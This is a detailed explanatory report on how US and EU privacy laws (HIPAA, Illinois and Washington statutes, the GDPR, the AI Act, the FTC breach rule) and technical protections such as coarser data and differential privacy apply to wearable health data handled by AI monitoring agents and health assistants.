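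The privacy rule under the main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), applies only to certain holders of health data, however sensitive the data is. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), the rule covers health plans, clearinghouses (which convert billing data between formats) and health care providers that handle standard transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. It also covers their business associates, which are companies that handle patient data for them.

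A company that sells rings or a chatbot directly to the public is normally none of these, so HIPAA doesn't cover the ring maker's file. HIPAA would cover the same 28 nights of readings if the woman's clinic had given her the ring and stored the readings in her medical record, or if the maker ran a ring programme for her health plan. If she asks her hospital to send her records to a consumer assistant, HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but generally not the assistant's.

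HIPAA doesn't cover the ring maker's file, but Washington State's consumer health data law and the Federal Trade Commission's breach rule apply to some companies outside HIPAA. In November 2025, Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which would create similar privacy, security and breach rules for health data that HIPAA doesn't cover, including data from smartwatches and health apps. Congress has not passed it, and broader privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 never reached a vote of the full House.

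### Two routes to de-identified data

If the woman's health plan holds the file instead, HIPAA applies. The plan can de-identify the file in either of two ways, after which HIPAA no longer restricts its use or disclosure.

The first, called Safe Harbor, requires the plan to remove 18 kinds of identifier. HHS's list includes names, email addresses, account numbers, device serial numbers and IP addresses. The plan must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the woman from what is left.

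The list also covers every part of a date except the year, so the plan would have to replace her 28 dates with labels such as "night 1". The guidance rules out any detail about an event more specific than its year, which, read strictly, includes clock times. If the plan reads the rule less strictly and keeps the bedtimes, someone with a copy of the same data under her name could still identify her record. By the earlier calculation, 28 bedtimes are more than enough to do this, even without the dates.

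The random code can stay if the plan doesn't share the table linking it to her and uses the code for nothing else. A code computed from her email address would break the rule, because the code can't be derived from information about her.

The second route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude, and document, that there is only a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify her from the file, alone or with other reasonably available information. The rule sets no numerical limit. HHS suggests that the expert consider how consistently a detail recurs for the same person, whether other sources list it alongside a name, and how well it distinguishes her from other people.

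An expert who relies on HHS's guidance could easily underestimate the risk from the ring data. HHS says blood sugar results vary too much to be a good identifier. Nightly heart rates vary too, but a second copy of the same nights contains the same variations, so the two copies can be matched. HHS also reasoned that laboratory results rarely circulate with names attached outside health care, whereas the ring's maker, the user's phone and an AI assistant may each hold a named copy of the ring data.

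### Is a pulse waveform on HIPAA's list?

The plan may also want to share the raw waveform. If the waveform is an identifier, the plan would have to remove it under Safe Harbor and could share it as de-identified data only through expert determination.

Two items on the list might apply, though neither mentions pulse waves or ECGs. The first is "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints", where the word "including" allows for other identifiers. The second is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

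A waveform is arguably an identifier because it comes from one person's body and software can sometimes recognise it. It can't name anyone without a reference recording, but that doesn't rule it out as an identifier, since a fingerprint also has to be matched to a stored print.

The case against treating pulse data as biometric data is that a fingerprint stays much the same for decades, whereas software recognises people by their pulse much less accurately after even a day. Hallaj and colleagues report that the American Academy of Ophthalmology advises against treating retinal images as biometric identifiers in clinical research. They point out that image quality varies and that retinas change with age, disease and treatment. Similar objections apply to pulse waves. Another argument is that researchers already publish ECG datasets on the understanding that an ECG is not an identifier. Hallaj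 and colleagues add that institutions differ on what they count as protected.

The evidence so far doesn't show that a pulse waveform identifies a person as well as a fingerprint does. Better recognition models could change that, but new research is slow to affect how Safe Harbor applies. According to HHS, merely knowing about studies of re-identification methods doesn't give a data holder "actual knowledge" that its own file could identify someone.

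### The closed list in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, is unusually powerful because people can sue companies directly for damages. It defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. The list is closed, so pulse waves, ECGs and walking patterns are not biometric identifiers, and neither is anything in the woman's file.

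The Act apparently would not cover even a company that used her pulse to unlock her watch, but it might cover a phone that reads her pulse from a video of her face if the software also maps the face's geometry.

California's consumer privacy law defines biometric information more broadly. Its examples include walking patterns and "sleep, health, or exercise data that contain identifying information". But the definition covers such data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, to establish a person's identity. It would probably not cover sleep data that a smart-ring maker records only to report back to the wearer.

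### Three categories in the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies of every kind, so it covers the consumer products that HIPAA leaves out. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Someone can be identifiable indirectly, for example through a code or factors specific to their physical or physiological identity. The woman's file is therefore personal data for the ring maker, which can look up the code.

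Health data is personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals their health status. In 2015, EU data protection regulators advised that raw sensor data counts as health data if someone could use it, alone or with other data, to draw a conclusion about a person's health or health risks. That advice predates the GDPR, but four weeks of heart-rate and sleep data fit that description well, especially in a service that offers health advice. The GDPR forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

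Biometric data has a narrower definition. It must result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and it must allow or confirm their unique identification. The law gives it special protection only when the purpose of the processing is to identify someone uniquely. A holiday photo of a face, for example, doesn't get this protection, but a face template that a border gate computes from it does.

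A watch processes specially protected biometric data when it compares a pulse waveform with a stored template to check who is wearing it, but not when it only computes a heart rate from the waveform. An embedding from a foundation model is a harder case, because the model may group recordings by person even though the company uses the embedding only to predict illness. If the legal test is the purpose of the processing, the embedding gets no special protection as biometric data.

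This gap matters little for heart data in the EU, because the law already gives it special protection as health data. It matters more for raw motion data, which can identify people by their walk but may not reveal much about their health. The stricter rules would apply once someone tried to identify people from motion data, but that person would already have a copy of it.

### Facts that someone could infer

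In August 2022, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the GDPR's rules on sensitive data can cover information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly (case C-184/20). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required some people to declare their interests, which could include naming a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published parts of these declarations online. The Court held that publishing the name could reveal someone's sexual orientation, even though the declaration never stated it.

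By the same logic, the woman's file could be sensitive because of what someone might deduce from it. For instance, a lasting rise in her heart rate might suggest pregnancy, and that deduction can get the same protection even if it is wrong. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the revealed information is accurate, and whether or not the company was looking for it.

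Shopping lists, travel records and bedtimes all allow some inference about health, so if a faint possibility were enough, nearly all personal data would be sensitive. In a 2024 ruling on online pharmacy orders, the Court accepted conclusions that were probable but not certain, but it didn't say how probable they had to be. A heart-rate record on a health service clearly counts as health data, while a single bedtime in a chat about train times may not.

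### Coded data in someone else's hands

The ring maker now sends the file to a university but keeps the table that links the code to the woman. Under the GDPR, this is pseudonymisation. Hallaj and colleagues write that pseudonymised data is still personal data. That is true for the ring maker, but since September 2025 it has not necessarily been true for everyone else.

The change came from a dispute about a failed Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

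*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, explains that coded data should not be regarded as personal data "in all cases and for every person". Depending on the circumstances, coding can prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, and the data is then not personal for that recipient. But the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, could identify the people whose comments it collected, so it had to tell them at that point that Deloitte would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

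The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions. The ruling also applies to the GDPR because the two laws define personal data in essentially the same way, as Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains.

Whether the woman's file is personal data depends on whether the recipient could identify her. The GDPR counts any means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A university with no other data about her probably can't identify her, so the file may not be personal data there. An insurer whose wellness programme holds records of the same nights under her name probably can, so the same file would be personal data for the insurer. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the Court indicated that a method isn't reasonably likely to be used if it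 is illegal or takes disproportionate effort.

The ring maker must tell the woman who the recipients of her data will be, even if the university could never identify her.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. This resembles the SRB ruling, but the proposal added that information would not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. The Court had been stricter in a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, where it held that data could be personal for the company supplying it because the recipients could identify people. If the university passed the woman's file to the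 insurer, the proposal would have made it easier for the university to argue that it had never held personal data.

The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, opposed the change. EDPS head Wojciech Wiewiórowski said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

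Member states removed the new definition from their draft in February 2026 and also dropped a companion article that would have let the Commission set criteria for when coded data stops being personal. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a replacement article that would move the "reasonably likely" test from the GDPR's introductory recitals into its binding text. The Board would also write an opinion on when coding effectively prevents others from identifying someone. Supporters of the Commission's version object to giving regulators this task. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the same authorities had already stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything".

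The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. It keeps the current definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the EU's online privacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). For now, the existing definition and the SRB ruling apply.

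The package also contains an exception for sensitive data in AI systems, but it may not help health assistants much. The April draft limited the exception to sensitive data that a company processes incidentally, without intending to. A service that invites users to connect their heart-rate records plainly intends to process health data.

### Fixed lists and changing risks

These tests differ in how they respond when identification becomes easier.

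| Test | What decides the answer | Could a better attack change it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIPAA's Safe Harbor | Whether 18 kinds of identifier are gone | Rarely, unless the holder knows that its own file could identify someone |
| HIPAA's expert route | The risk that an expected recipient could identify someone | Yes |
| Illinois's definition | Whether the data is of a kind on the list | No |
| GDPR, personal data | The means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use | Yes |
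| GDPR, special protection for biometric data | Whether the purpose is to identify someone | No |

Fixed lists of identifiers are easy to apply and check, but they fit the measured risks poorly. Safe Harbor's main effect on the woman's file is to remove the dates, which makes it unsuitable for research on seasonal illness. Yet if the clock times stay in, removing the dates gives little protection against someone who has a copy of the same nights' data with her name on it. Checking the file against a list can't reveal whether such a copy exists, because someone else holds it.

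The flexible tests take such copies into account, but they are much harder to apply because a ring maker can't know everything a recipient holds, and its assessment can go out of date. If a wellness company leaks its customers' sleep records next year, a file that was safe to share this year could become easy to match. HIPAA doesn't require an expert's finding to expire, but some experts set an end date for this reason.

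Research rules have a similar weakness. The US National Institutes of Health has required the researchers it funds to plan for data sharing since 2023, but Nebeker and colleagues point out that its policy did not account for the possibility that raw motion data could identify people. They want funders to set rules according to the type of sensor, its sampling rate and the length of the recording. Such rules would distinguish four weeks of raw waveforms from four weeks of nightly averages, which now count as the same kind of data if neither includes a name.

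## What must a company do when it runs a monitoring agent?

A company that runs a monitoring agent must get consent for what the agent collects, control who receives the data, report unauthorised disclosures and delete records on request. These duties come mainly from a breach rule enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a few state laws in the United States, and from the stricter GDPR in the European Union. American enforcement has mostly targeted apps that sent health data to advertisers, so it gives little guidance on an agent's memory, its inferences or the models it helps to train.

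| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| GDPR | Applies since May 25, 2018 |
| Washington State's My Health My Data Act | Applies since March 31, 2024, and to small businesses since June 30, 2024 |
| FTC's amended breach rule | Applies since July 29, 2024 |
| EU AI Act, bans on some emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Apply since February 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duty to tell people about emotion recognition | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
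| EU AI Act, wider duties for these systems | Due in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 |
| European Health Data Space, rules on wellness apps and reuse | Start on March 26, 2029 |

Suppose a woman in Seattle connects her ring to a monitoring agent, and her sister in Helsinki does the same.

### Consent at sign-up

Washington's Act lets a company collect the Seattle woman's health data only if she consents to a specified purpose or the company needs the data to provide something she asked for. Consent must be a clear and specific opt-in, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. The company needs separate consent to share her data, and a signed authorisation, valid for one year, to sell it. She can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

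In Helsinki, the company normally needs the sister's explicit consent because the GDPR treats the record as health data. She has to state her agreement, for example by ticking a box beside a sentence that describes the use, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Under a principle called purpose limitation, the company must also name its purposes in advance and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with them. It can't, for instance, quietly use data collected for sleep coaching to price insurance.

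Under the *ŌURA Health Privacy Policy* (2026), Oura processes sensitive data only with consent, but users can sometimes give that consent through their actions, such as adding a health tag in the app. An action can be enough for ordinary consent, but it is a weak basis for explicit consent, because someone who tags a night with "cramps" hasn't stated that she agrees to Oura processing her data.

Assistants also differ in how much one agreement covers. Google says that full access for its Coach includes logged and predicted menstrual cycles. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, can read Apple Health in a US beta, but its access is narrower. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude with iOS apps*, Claude reads the data only when a question requires it, and the user chooses which types to share. This arrangement suits someone who asks occasional questions, but an agent that has to notice changes without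 being asked needs ongoing access.

### The connector and the model provider

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule applies to vendors of personal health records, which can draw health information from several sources and which the individual controls or someone manages mainly for her. An agent that combines ring data, medical records and chat very likely qualifies. Venable's *FTC Announces Final Changes to Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) explains that the rule also covers related companies that send data to the record or read data from it. Some companies that provide connectors therefore have duties of their own.

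If the agent's developer rents its language model from another company, that company is probably a "third party service provider". In guidance for businesses, the FTC uses this term for firms whose services involve using, maintaining, disclosing or disposing of health information for a vendor. A service provider that discovers a breach must tell the vendor, which then tells the users.

Under the GDPR, such a provider is a processor and needs a contract that limits it to the developer's instructions. If the provider uses the Helsinki sister's data to train its own models, it is no longer just following those instructions and needs its own legal basis for the training.

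Connector companies often disclaim responsibility for health data once they have passed it on. NiaHealth, which links health records to ChatGPT and Claude, tells users that it cannot control or see what those services do with the data. That is probably accurate, but it leaves users to check each company's settings. A developer can avoid some of these transfers by running the model itself. Oura does this for questions about menstrual cycles, pregnancy and menopause, using a model that it trained further and hosts in its own cloud.

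### Continuous collection and memory

Before the agent starts work in Helsinki, the company must carry out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for large-scale use of health data. In it, the company describes the processing, assesses whether each part is necessary, and sets out the risks to users and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the regulator before the processing begins. A useful assessment of a monitoring agent would include a count of the copies of each night's data and a list of who could match them.

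The GDPR's minimisation principle limits data collection to what its purpose requires. Google's Coach can collect a user's rough location even when she isn't using it, so that its advice suits the local weather, and Google deletes this data after 30 days. Fitting advice to the weather, such as suggesting a treadmill during a storm, is a real purpose, but the phone could fetch the weather when she opens the app, without Google keeping a month of her locations.

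A memory that contains a health fact is a health record, so a company has the same duties for it as for any other health record. Anthropic says Claude's memory is designed to keep sensitive health information out of future conversations, which is more a statement of intent than a guarantee. Oura lets users view and delete the memories its Advisor has stored.

### An alert nobody asked for

The GDPR restricts decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. This restriction probably doesn't apply when the agent tells the Helsinki sister that her heart rate has been high for a week, because the alert only gives her information.

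The GDPR's rule on automated decisions would apply if an insurer automatically raised a user's premium because of the agent's risk score. The agent's developer could be responsible too. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. For health data, such a decision generally requires the person's explicit consent or a specific law, along with safeguards such as a right to human review.

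Google warns that some of its coaching notifications may include health data, which anyone near the phone could read. Users can turn these notifications off, but the GDPR calls for protective settings by default. A generic message such as "You have a new health update" would reveal less.

Stress alerts fall under the AI Act, which regulates systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Act's definition of biometric data can cover a pulse because, unlike the GDPR's, it doesn't require that the data can identify someone uniquely. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission wrote in February 2025 guidance that this exception does not cover general monitoring of stress at work. An employer's wellness agent that scores staff stress from watch data is therefore likely to be illegal in the EU.

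A company may give the sister a stress score at home, but it has to tell her if it uses emotion recognition on her. It's unclear whether every stress score counts as emotion recognition, because the Act excludes physical states such as fatigue, and arousal isn't always emotional. A company that advertises its score as a measure of how users feel would struggle to argue that it measures only a physical state.

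The Act also bans using biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. Pregnancy and illness are not on that list. A company whose agent infers them may still face the wider duties that start in 2027, and it must already comply with the GDPR.

### Sharing with a doctor, a relative or the wrong person

Oura's Enterprise Platform lets a user share data with a doctor, coach, employer or anyone else who invites her. The invitation must specify the type of data and the period. Once she accepts, the recipient becomes legally responsible for its copy of the data. She can later stop sharing and delete what is on the platform, but she can't delete what the recipient has already extracted.

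An agent can also share data itself. OpenAI gives the example of sending a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. Before ChatGPT shares this data through another connected service, extra safeguards check that the sharing matches what the user asked for, and ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm. OpenAI doesn't publish how often these checks fail.

If the check fails and the agent emails the Seattle woman's manager about her heart rate, the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) appears to cover the mistake, because it defines a breach to include unauthorised disclosures as well as hacks. The FTC also expects companies to limit sharing unless users have exercised "meaningful choice", and it doesn't consider a disclosure buried in a long privacy policy enough.

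The company must notify affected users without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the company must notify the FTC at the same time as the users, according to JD Supra's *FTC Announces Final Changes to Health Breach Notification Rule*. It must also tell the news media if 500 or more of the affected people live in one state. The company must report smaller breaches to the FTC in a yearly log.

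The rule also covers "emergent health data", meaning health information inferred from other kinds of information, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Updates Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024). The rule exempts data encrypted to a federal standard, but that exemption wouldn't apply to the email to the manager, who could read it.

### What enforcement has shown

The FTC brought its first two cases under the rule in 2023. GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines, had told Facebook, Google and others about users' prescriptions and health conditions, and paid $1.5 million. Premom, an ovulation tracker, had shared health data with analytics companies and paid $200,000, half of it to the FTC and half to two states and the District of Columbia.

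These sums are far below the theoretical maximum. In 2024, Faegre Drinker put the maximum penalty at $51,744 per violation. If the FTC counted each user whom a company failed to notify as one violation, the maximum for 10,000 users would be about $517 million.

Flo Health, which makes a period tracker, had settled with the FTC in 2021 over similar sharing. The FTC based that case on the general ban on deceptive practices instead of the breach rule, and it ended without a fine. Flo's users then sued. In August 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had violated California's wiretapping law by using software that Flo had built into its app to record what users entered. Google and Flo had agreed to pay a combined $56 million. Meta disputed the verdict.

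The Meta verdict matters for agents because Meta didn't make the app. A company can be liable for what its code collects inside someone else's health product. California's law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so private suits may worry companies more than the FTC does.

In July 2026 the FTC, California and Utah sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers over both data sharing and billing (PYMNTS, *FTC Lawsuit Signals Regulatory Linkage of Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Six weeks later the FTC voted unanimously to withdraw its 2021 policy statement that the breach rule applied to makers of health apps (Johnson, *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach*, 2026).

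Despite that headline, the duty to notify remains, because the rescinded statement was only guidance. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the 2024 rule had already superseded the statement. The Commission also cited the president's deregulatory agenda, which may hint at lighter enforcement, although the Hims & Hers case suggests otherwise.

### Wellness data in Europe from 2029

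The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation on access to health records and their reuse. From March 2029, a company that claims its wellness app can exchange data with electronic health records must label the app to show it meets the EU's specifications. The app may send data to the Helsinki sister's medical record only if she consents.

The rules on reuse go further and will let researchers, companies and public bodies apply to a national authority for health data, including data from wellness apps. The authority will normally provide anonymised data. If a project needs coded records of individuals, the applicant must work in a secure system and may not try to identify anyone. The regulation forbids using the data to advertise or to worsen someone's insurance terms.

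The sister can opt out, but nobody has to ask for her consent first. An opt-out produces larger and more representative datasets, which helps research on conditions that few volunteers have. But years of her sleep records could reach a researcher because she never noticed a setting. Keeping the data inside a secure system reduces the linkage risk much more than removing her name would.

### What four companies promise

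The table compares the written terms of four assistants. The terms come from OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (updated in November 2026), Google's help pages and Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, which describes a preview for US subscribers. Those for Claude come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and the company's statements about health data.

| | ChatGPT | Google Health Coach | Copilot Health | Claude |
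| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Not on synced data; possibly on chats about it, depending on settings | Only if the user opts in to research | None | Not on health data; on other chats if the user allows it |
| Retention | Synced data until up to 30 days after disconnection; chats until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes the data or leaves | Chats for 18 months by default; no stored copy of wearable data | Chats until the user deletes them; up to five years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
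| Human review | OpenAI "may review content" | After feedback, or with research consent | Not mentioned on the help page | Not mentioned on the health pages |
| Separation from other chats | None by default; the user can set up a separate project | Chats stay in the health app unless the user shares data with other Google services | Separate from ordinary Copilot chats | Health questions sit among other chats, with limits on memory |
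| Deletion | Disconnecting leaves any figures already in chats | Leaving doesn't delete data shared with other Google services | One command deletes chats, profile and connections | Deleted chats leave the servers within 30 days |

Microsoft's promise on training is the simplest. OpenAI's depends on a distinction that users could easily miss. If the Seattle woman's watch reports a resting heart rate of 61, OpenAI won't train on that entry, but it may train on a ChatGPT answer that repeats the figure, unless she has turned the training setting off.

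OpenAI's earlier terms were stricter. In *What is ChatGPT Health?*, the company promised not to train its foundation models on health chats, files or memories, which it kept in a separate space. When OpenAI announced the service, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Record that it was crucial for this separation to be "airtight". OpenAI has since dropped the separation as the default for new chats, though old health chats keep their original limits.

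Anthropic's position is also more complicated than the table shows. When it launched the health features, Anthropic wrote that it does not train models on users' health data, but it didn't specify whether that includes a heart rate that a user types into an ordinary chat. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* also permits it to use aggregated health data to develop and improve its services.

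Sending feedback can change who sees a user's data and how long a company keeps it. If a user of Google's Coach sends feedback on an answer, trained reviewers may read the conversation along with related health data and activity logs. Anthropic keeps data connected with feedback for five years. Someone who taps a thumbs-down because the advice was poor probably doesn't expect either.

Google's research option needs particular care because people who join may contribute sensor data, locations and conversations, and Google may make some of the data public. Google describes the data as de-identified because it lacks names, email addresses and other direct identifiers, but removing these doesn't by itself prevent someone from linking the data to a person.

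### Can one consent cover an inference nobody foresaw?

An agent is useful partly because it finds things its user didn't think to ask about. Someone who agrees to have her health data analysed for "trends" has arguably agreed to such findings. If the company asked again for consent to every possible inference, it would send users dozens of prompts, which most people would approve without reading.

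The case against broad consent is that people can't make an informed choice about a use nobody has described to them. A woman who connects her ring to sleep better may not know that the same data can indicate pregnancy or depression. Washington's Act supports this objection. It treats inferring health data as a form of collection, and it requires new consent before a company collects categories of data that its privacy policy didn't disclose.

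The company has to ask for consent before the agent looks for anything sensitive. If the agent asks "May I look for signs of pregnancy?" only when it has found some, the question reveals the finding. The most defensible design seems to be a short list of sensitive inferences, each switched off until the user turns it on. This would miss some useful discoveries, but a general consent could still cover ordinary ones, such as a rise in resting heart rate, if the agent reported the change without guessing at the cause.

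### Does a long baseline conflict with minimisation?

Minimisation means keeping no more data than the purpose requires. A monitoring agent needs some history because it can't recognise an unusual night without knowing what is usual, but that history can be short. For their broker, the program that stands between the model and the data, Kodathala and colleagues define a user's normal range by the median and the middle half of the values from her last 28 valid days on one device, and require at least 14 such days.

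The software needs 28 nightly heart-rate averages to keep this range up to date. A minute-by-minute record of the same nights, at eight hours each, contains 13,440 readings. If the broker releases only a comparison, the language model needs neither the averages nor the minute-by-minute readings.

Some reasonable questions need more than 28 days of data. A user may want to know whether her sleep has changed since she started a medicine two years ago, and better software may extract more from old readings. These are fair reasons to let her keep a long history, but weaker reasons for the company to hold all of it in full detail by default. Daily averages would answer the question about the medicine, and possible future usefulness isn't a purpose under the GDPR.

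### What does deletion reach?

When the Helsinki sister asks for erasure, the company must delete its own copy and tell everyone it sent the data to, unless telling them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Washington's Act goes further by requiring the recipients the company notifies to delete the data too. In practice, users still have to track down copies themselves. Oura says it can't recall data that another company has already received, and advises users to ask that company directly.

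Memories are hard to delete selectively because they mix facts from different times. If an agent has stored a memory that a user "sleeps badly when stressed", it may be impossible to tell which nights that came from. Oura warns in its deletion instructions that removing health data for any period also deletes the entire Advisor chat history and every memory, because memories have no dates. Someone who wants to erase one painful week therefore loses the Advisor's chats and memories from all other times as well. Labelling each memory with its sources would allow a narrower deletion, but would require keeping more records about the user.

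Removing data from trained models is harder still. Anthropic tells users that if they withdraw permission for training, their data remains in models it has already trained. One view is that this is acceptable because a single person barely affects a large model, and retraining it for each request would be too expensive. The opposing view is that a model can reveal whose data it learned from, at least in small tests, so deleting the source file doesn't always remove every trace of that person.

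In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board advised that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. European regulators must judge this case by case, and they can order a company to delete a model that it trained unlawfully. The FTC similarly required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 to destroy any algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. Both remedies address unlawful training, so they don't settle what a company owes someone who agreed to the use of her data and later changed her mind.

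### Whose data is it when people share a device?

If the Seattle woman's husband borrows her watch for a week, the agent stores his heartbeats under her name without his consent. Washington's Act requires consent from the person the data describes, and the exception for a requested service doesn't obviously cover him, since he requested nothing. His data also distorts her normal range, which could trigger a false alert.

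Companies can fairly say they have no way of knowing whose data they receive. OpenAI tells users to connect only their own records and to use a separate account or project for someone else's. This makes the customer responsible for keeping people's data separate, which is reasonable when they upload records deliberately but less so when someone borrows their watch. It is even less reasonable for a bed sensor, which can record a partner or guest every night.

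After an unusual night, the agent could ask the woman "Was this you?" and let her delete her husband's data before it learns from them. This is simpler and more private than comparing each night's pulse with hers and discarding the nights that don't match. If the agent did that, the GDPR would protect the readings as biometric data too. The company would also have to process the husband's pulse in order to exclude him, and recognition errors would often lead it to discard the woman's own nights.

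## Which technical protections work, and what do they cost?

No single technical protection works against all the main threats. If a model runs on the user's device, companies don't need a copy of her data. Differential privacy limits what a published dataset can reveal about any one person. But neither stops an assistant from inferring a pregnancy from a record it has permission to read. Software that disguises a heartbeat can fool the recognition system it was trained against, but an attacker who retrains that system on disguised signals can recover most of the identities.

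The threats are identification, inference and leakage, and a protection can work well against one and do nothing about the others.

### Coarser data

The simplest protection is to share less detail. Averaging a pulse waveform into minute-by-minute heart rate removes the shape of the pulse wave and the beat timing needed to detect an irregular rhythm. But the averages can still be used to match two copies of the same record, and Google's tests of derived figures showed that they support most inferences nearly as well as the full waveform.

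Removing the PPG waveform may not stop software from identifying the wearer. *Person Re-identification Attack on Wearable Sensing* (2021) found that heart rate and breathing rate computed from the waveform identified people about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as the waveform itself. The test used short recordings of hand gestures, so it doesn't show that daily averages would identify people as well.

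Lowering the sampling rate blurs the pulse wave but keeps its rhythm. In one study, accuracy fell by only about five percentage points at 20 readings a second. Shifting the dates leaves the clock times and the order of the nights intact, so an attacker needs only a few more nights of data to find a match.

Removing names and replacing nightly data with weekly summaries doesn't always prevent records from being matched. In *Aim High, Stay Private*, Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025) compared two files from a study of about 600 first-year students at the University of Vermont, one containing mostly Oura ring data and the other survey answers. They looked for rows with the same week, the same stress score and similar sleep times, and found only four matches. The test was easier than a real attack because both files contained the same stress scores.

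### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about a procedure that releases information, such as a program that publishes average heart rates. The procedure adds randomness, so that any result would be almost as likely if one person's data were different or missing. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A procedure *M* satisfies the guarantee if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

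Pr[*M*(*D*₁) is in *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) is in *S*].

A smaller privacy budget, written ε (epsilon), gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, a result can be at most 1.11 times as likely with a woman's data as without it. Someone who was 50% sure that she took part could become at most 52.5% sure after seeing the result. The limit is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5. These limits apply to any possible attack, and real attacks usually achieve much less.

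The amount of noise that differential privacy adds depends on how much one person can change the result. Suppose an app publishes the average nightly heart rate of 10,000 users, after forcing each value into the range from 40 to 120 beats a minute. One person can move the average by at most 80 / 10,000, or 0.008 beats a minute. A standard method divides this by the privacy parameter ε to get the typical size of the noise. At ε = 0.1, that is 0.08 beats a minute, which is too small to notice. Releasing one woman's heart rate with the same guarantee would require typical noise of 80 / 0.1, or 800 beats a minute. Differential privacy therefore works for group statistics but not for an assistant that has to tell a user her own heart rate.

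Long records are hard to protect because every release uses some of the privacy budget. Under basic composition, the simplest rule, the daily budgets add up, so 0.1 a day becomes 36.5 over a year. A year's results could be about 7 quadrillion times as likely with the woman's data as without it, which is no practical guarantee of privacy. To keep the year's total at 1, the app could use only about 0.0027 a day. The typical noise in the average for 10,000 users would then be about 3 beats a minute, enough to hide many of the changes a researcher might look for.

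*Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (2025) uses a more careful accounting method that usually gives a lower total, and suggests that a device could stop sharing data once it has used up its privacy budget. If one accepts roughly a one-in-a-million chance that the limit fails, another standard formula, advanced composition, reduces the year's total from 36.5 to about 14, which is still a weak guarantee. A company could also offer a separate guarantee for each day, but this would protect what happened on one night and not a habit that recurs every night.

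### Synthetic data from rings and surveys

Ghasemizade and colleagues used differential privacy to create synthetic versions of their two files. Their method, AIM, counts how often small combinations of values occur, adds noise to the counts and generates artificial rows that match the noisy counts. They tried values of ε from 1 to 100 and recommend 5 for this data. The table shows how well the synthetic data preserved two findings. R² is the share of the variation in stress scores that a model explains.

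| | Original data | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting stress, mainly from survey answers (R²) | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Change in stress score for each hour slept beyond the student's own average | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.94 |

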